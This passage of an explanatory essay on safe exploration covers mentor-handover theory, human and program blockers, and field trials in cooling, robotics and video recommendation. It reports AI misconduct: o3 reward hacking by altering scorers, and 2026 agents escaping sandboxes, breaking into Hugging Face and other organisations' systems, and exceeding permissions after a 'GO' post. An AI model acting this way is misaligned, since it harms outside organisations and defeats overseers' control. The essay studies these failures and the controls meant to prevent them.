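The second rule is for safety, and the third lets the agent learn what its mentors know. If L is 1,999, the agent hands over to a mentor once it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that every future reward will be −L, because the expected average would then be at most −1, even with perfect rewards in all other cases.

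Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on the agent's *regret*, here the number of steps at which its prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's. Over T steps, this number grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, where ε can be any small positive number and also sets what counts as noticeable. The share of such steps therefore shrinks towards zero. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent would eventually catch up with a single mentor, with no limit on how long that would take.

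"Eventually" can still mean a long time. With γ at 0.99, the mentors' random turns at around the millionth step last about 230 steps, with gaps of about 100 steps, so the mentors make about 70% of the choices at that stage. Their share falls to about 26% by the billionth step and 4% by the trillionth. This would take up far too much of the mentors' time if they are people, but they could also be trusted programs.

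The guarantee of safety is that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent never causes the event E until a mentor has done so. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E, and $C$ is a constant. The proof again uses imaginary hells. Among the worlds the agent considers possible are some that behave normally until E first happens and then pay −L for ever. If E is simple, these worlds have enough weight to drag the expected reward below −1 as soon as the agent considers causing E. If a mentor or the world itself causes E first, the agent hands over to a mentor at once, who can shut it down if necessary.

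Every extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that designers need, and a large L makes the agent slow to learn. If they choose an L just large enough to cover events of a certain complexity, the theorem implies that the mentors must cause an event 20 bits simpler about 6,500 times before the agent will cause it itself. A large L also weakens the guarantee of performance. The full bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls includes the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. No shortfall is larger than 1, so the sum over T steps can't exceed T anyway, and with L at only 1,000 the bound adds no information until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent might learn much faster than the bound requires, but nobody has tested this by running it.

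Nobody can run the ideal agent exactly, because it weighs every possible program, which no computer can do. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favor simple explanations, could approximate it. They say experiments are needed to find out whether any setting is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. In the four-action example, "the agent takes C" and "the agent takes D" are about equally simple events, so an L large enough to prevent one prevents the other. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, and a short program can recognise it, the agent won't be the first to achieve it. The paper suggests adding more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. The agent could then learn C from a mentor who knew about it, but the mentor would have made the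 discovery.

The guarantee does not cover complicated events, so the agent may be the first to cause one, whether good or bad. An event's complexity depends on the length of the program that recognises it, which may not match how briefly people can describe it. For example, "someone has been hurt" is a short sentence, but a program that recognises injuries from camera images is long.

The mentors have to be safe in every situation where the agent might hand over control, including ones they would never have got into themselves. A good driver who takes the wheel halfway through someone else's manoeuvre may not be able to prevent a crash. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but not stop the successor.

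## Experiments on limiting what an agent may try in training

Experimenters have tested limits that are cruder than the theoretical ones but work with ordinary neural networks. Some stop a harmful action before the agent takes it. Others only change what the agent learns after it acts, so they can't prevent irreversible damage the first time.

Some of the harm to prevent is accidental, like action D. The rest comes from reward hacking, which training makes more common because it earns high reward, as when the seekers in hide-and-seek rode boxes.

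### Reward hacking by language models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that language models also cheat on tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software and AI-research tasks, had tried the tasks on people and models beforehand to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. Some models still cheated, typically by altering the program that scored them or by finding the stored answer and submitting it.

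Most of METR's figures concern an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a collection of tasks called HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on another collection, RE-Bench, which works out to at least 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests that reward hacking is more common on RE-Bench because the model can read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks may also be harder.

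The true rates could be well above these. METR picked out suspicious runs by searching for implausibly high scores and by having a second language model read the transcripts. On a batch of runs by an older model, the two methods together found five real cases. The score search missed two of them and the second model missed one.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR concedes that the story was contrived and o3 may have noticed. People who did METR's tasks were paid for high scores, and METR knows of only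 one who cheated in a comparable way.

According to METR, models cheat on the tests because the tests resemble the tasks on which developers train them by reinforcement learning, where cheating would have earned a reward. This is plausible, but METR inferred it from examining finished models and did not train any. METR also warns against penalising every hack that a monitor catches, because training could then favour hacks that the monitor misses. It would rather use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring program and then close them.

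### Blocking by a person, then by a program

The most direct limit is a person who watches the agent and stops it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on Atari games:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent gets a penalty.
2. A neural network, the blocker, trains on the record to imitate the person's decisions.
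3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at full speed. The blocker never stops watching.

An agent's deaths in an Atari game do no real harm, so the researchers had to choose certain events to count as catastrophes. Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
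| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 1 per 200 |

The person watched for about four and a half hours. Blocking did not visibly harm learning, and the blocked agents earned much more reward than agents that received only the penalty. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. However, a single move at the last moment was enough to avert each of the three catastrophes, but in many real accidents the decisive mistake comes much earlier.

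Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, the agent's death, can raise its score. An agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the easy first level and scores more than it would on the second. An early blocker seemed to work for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker did not stop this, presumably because its training data contained few similar examples, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

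## Records from systems in use: machines, services and software agents

Mistakes are more serious in a working building or an online service than in the game Road Runner, where nobody gets hurt if a blocker misses a death. Several companies have still let agents explore in these settings, within limits that the operators set. Some of the best records come from cooling equipment, robots and video recommendations. In 2026 software agents also went outside their limits, and the largest of these incidents led to unusually detailed public accounts.

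### Cooling Google's data centres

Data centre operators adjust fans, pumps and chillers to remove the heat from servers with as little electricity as possible. Google began with a program that only gave advice, and managers decided whether to follow it. The cooling systems used around 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review (2018). DeepMind claims the same reduction for the cooling bill.

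The operators learned some new practices from the program, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but following its advice by hand took too much effort. In 2018 Google therefore gave it direct control at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe what happens every five minutes:

1. The program takes readings from thousands of sensors.
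2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program rejects actions in which it has low confidence and actions that would break the operators' safety constraints. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a second set of constraints before carrying it out.

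Operators can take back control at any time, and the cooling then runs on ordinary rules. If the program breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

Rejecting low-confidence actions is the reverse of the optimistic rule, which favours the actions the agent has the least information about. Google also kept the program within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. The improvement still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The program learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which surprised the operators. So an agent that avoids uncertain actions can still find something new if it can confidently predict the result from its existing data.

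These percentages compare the program with the same sites' past performance, so they may include the effects of weather or other changes to the equipment. It is also unclear how much the program explored. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the program as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may only have predicted the effects of actions and chosen the best. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane have since called its algorithm similar to the reinforcement learning they used in two commercial cooling systems, where the agent deliberately explored.

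### Deliberate exploration in two cooling systems

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two cooling systems, one for several buildings on a university campus and the other for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Records of the existing controllers were available as demonstrations, but those controllers followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged throughout. A network trained on the records often learned to ignore the settings and predict everything from the sensor readings, so its predictions fitted the records well but were little use for choosing a better setting.

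An imitator doesn't need to know what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, but an agent trying to improve on the expert does. The agent's own choices varied much more and supplied that information, though only at about 300 examples a day. At each five-minute step, it did the following:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 of the limits on its actions.
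2. Several neural networks, each trained from a different random start, predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures. The more the networks disagreed, the less certain the agent was.
3. The agent kept a combination only if

$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$$

for each of those 24 quantities, where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction, $\sigma_c$ the spread of the predictions, $u$ the limit and $\alpha$ the strength of the caution.

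4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, counting uncertainty as a disadvantage. With a set probability it explored instead, drawing at random from the combinations that were left, and then uncertainty counted as an advantage.
5. The building's own management system checked the choice and could change it.

Suppose that α is 1 and a water temperature must not exceed 50 degrees. The agent adds the spread to the predicted temperature, so it keeps an action with a prediction of 47 and a spread of 2, but rejects one with a prediction of 47 and a spread of 4. Now suppose that two of the remaining actions are predicted to use 100 kilowatts with a spread of 1 and 102 kilowatts with a spread of 5. When the agent isn't exploring, it adds the spread here too, compares 101 with 107 and takes the first action. When it is exploring, it subtracts the spread, compares 99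 with 97 and leans towards the second. Even when exploring, it still adds the spread when it checks anything on the managers' list.

Luo and colleagues tested the agent for three months at each site, alternating daily with the ordinary controller. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These results are better evidence than the data-centre figures, because the two controllers ran the same equipment over the same months. Trane had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

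One saving came from making the water in the cooling towers colder. The towers then used more power, but the chillers ran efficiently enough to reduce total power use. It is less clear how much of the savings came from exploration. The savings increased over time, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was more data, software fixes or cooler weather. The trials were also too short for them to remove parts of the agent one at a time and measure the difference.

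The agent kept within its 24 limits on predicted quantities most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Facility managers could easily recognise bad situations but struggled to list them all in advance. The 59 limits on actions sometimes left the agent with no permitted action. The researchers and Trane corrected such mistakes as they found them. They could do so because slightly warm water does little harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

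### Robots that practise

A robot can break things when it explores, but most of what it breaks in a kitchen or a packing room is replaceable. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots use a model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Its training goes as follows:

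1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of one task.
2. The robot attempts that task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert operator takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the task will take, with a large penalty if the attempt is going to fail.
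4. Each action gets the label "positive" if it improved the robot's prospects by enough according to the second network, and "negative" if it did not. Every human correction counts as positive.
5. The model trains on all the actions, good and bad, with these labels attached. In use, it gets the label "positive" as part of its input, so it produces the better kind.

Before step 2, the robots could already do the tasks fairly well. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. More than 90% of attempts succeeded in every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

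The robots also improved without corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, their successes per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 uncorrected attempts. In a stricter test, the shirt started in a position that had often led the earlier model to fail, and an attempt counted as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. For box assembly, each round combined 600 solo attempts with 360 supervised ones. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

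Amin and colleagues describe the exploration as "largely greedy". New behaviour comes only from the randomness already in the model and from the operators' corrections. The robots therefore mostly do what the demonstrators did, but faster and more reliably. This makes them easy to predict, but they are unlikely to discover a very different way to fold a shirt.

DAgger's theory assumes that the expert always gives the right action. Amin and colleagues found that even skilled operators disrupt the task when they take over, vary in quality and cannot teach speed. The researchers use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past steps it would not manage by luck. They also retrain from the original model in each round, instead of the latest one, so that small changes do not build up. People still have to label the attempts and reset the scene, so more practice requires more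 human supervision.

### Exploring with a small share of the audience

A recommendation service can limit exploration to a few of its users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this at Google, on a short-video platform with billions of users. The platform's usual system recommends videos it predicts people will like and learns from their reactions. A new video that nobody has watched gets few recommendations, so it may stay unwatched even if it is good, just as action C stays untried when an agent always takes action A.

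The benefit of exploring is hard to measure. Showing people videos whose appeal is less certain often lowers engagement at first, and the gain comes months later, when the good videos have found an audience. In an ordinary test, only one group of users gets the exploring system, but both groups draw on the same collection of videos. A video that becomes popular in the first group soon reaches the second, so the difference between the groups disappears.

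Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. If 5% of users explore only 5% of the videos, each video gets about as much exploration as it would after a full launch. In the exploring group, the system reserved some places on the screen for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it could no longer use those places and competed with all the other videos. The researchers then counted how many videos did well on their own.

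| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration found future hits as well as videos with a small following. Part of the gain came from creators in the exploring group, who made more videos that later found an audience.

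Su and colleagues tested whether viewers benefit from a larger choice by hiding a random part of the collection for four weeks from a group that made up 5% of the platform's traffic. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further as the weeks passed. The researchers estimated satisfaction by predicting answers to a survey. They infer that a larger collection would have the opposite effect, though they accept that the benefit may level off.

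A third experiment tested exploration directly. For six weeks, 0.3% of traffic went to a version that ranked videos by a form of Thompson sampling, and another 0.3% went to the usual system. Positive reactions to videos less than an hour old rose by 1.5%, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. This is more convincing evidence that viewers gain, although the exploration was much milder than with the reserved places.

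If exploration lowered engagement by 1% for 5% of users, engagement across the platform would fall by 0.05%. Limiting exploration to a small share of traffic keeps the total loss small when each user loses only a little. It doesn't reduce the harm to any one user, and it gives little protection when a single action can cause great damage, such as breaking into another company's servers.

### Software agents that left their sandboxes

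Developers of software agents rely heavily on sandboxes like those that confined the island agents. In 2026 several agents got past such limits or took actions their instructions did not allow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal security tests, the company's agents escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI also reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access.

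Of the reports here, only the Institute's gives the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate. That rate is about 8%, though it would probably differ with other models or tasks. The other reports describe what went wrong, but not how often agents in the same position stayed within their limits. Published successes have the opposite bias, because a company that tries an agent on its cooling system and saves nothing has little reason to publish the result.

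### Did exploration cause the July breach?

The Hugging Face breach is the only one of these incidents with enough published detail to examine its causes. OpenAI investigated it, and so did two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The outside investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on a total of six days at OpenAI.

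In the test, each agent had to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board.

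OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the extra days of hacking did not improve their scores. An agent that was simply curious might also have entered Hugging Face's systems, but this one-sided effort fits reward seeking much better, though the agents were mistaken about what would be rewarded.

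Persistence also affected whether agents used the message board. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to use the board. Hard tasks keep agents working for longer, so these two findings may partly reflect the same effect.

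Exploration had its clearest role earlier, in training. Some training tasks lacked a tool or file that the agent needed, usually because of a fault in the setup. In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment until it found a way to exceed its permissions and change the time, and it earned a reward for doing so. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model that led the breach.

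This is exploration in the ordinary sense, followed by reinforcement. When a task is broken, every honest attempt fails, so only an attempt that uses a forbidden workaround receives a reward. That reward makes the agent more likely to use the workaround again. If the training compares attempts with one another, as GRPO does, it reinforces a single success among failures especially strongly. By the time of the July test, making the agents less random would probably have done little to stop them, because training had already made probing likely.

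Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, described the agent more mildly. He told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. His description is compatible with OpenAI's, because an agent can explore another company's systems carefully, without trying to do damage, while pursuing a score.

The agents' behaviour was also hard to predict, either from their instructions or from watching only one of them. OpenAI trains its models to work together when they have an approved tool for it, and believes they carried this habit into settings where they were meant to work alone. One agent recognised that its task did not cover an outside company's systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the same board, judged the activity wrong and refused to join in.

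The test's safeguards were weaker than those around OpenAI's products. OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products. Agents were then less likely to compromise systems, in the best case at least 100 times less likely.

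That experiment is the closest thing to a comparison group in the record. It changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it can't establish which part helped, and OpenAI calls the results preliminary. Instructions alone may not be enough, since METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. But if the results hold up, the same model can be far less dangerous in one setting than in another, and the choice of setting contributed substantially to the July breach.

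### Warnings, pauses and safety cases

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. In late June, an alert led staff to a security test that was using the board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. The theory of mentors assumes that the mentor takes over when called, but the staff who responded to this alert left the agents in control.

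After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the 20 September incident, OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent can take many actions in that time, and the company says it is working towards automatic shutdown for serious cases.

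OpenAI is also changing the reward, by extending its use of scoring programs that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task could then get some reward without hacking. However, agents might learn to call a task broken when it is only hard, so someone would have to check for that too.

Most of what is known about these changes and their results comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for access, though they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. If the logs also included the times an agent met a limit and stopped, researchers could estimate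 how well the limits work.

In September OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Developers would then decide whether to proceed before exploration begins, which is the right time when the harm would be irreversible. But the probing behind the July breach grew during training, so a developer would have to keep checking the argument as the agent learned.
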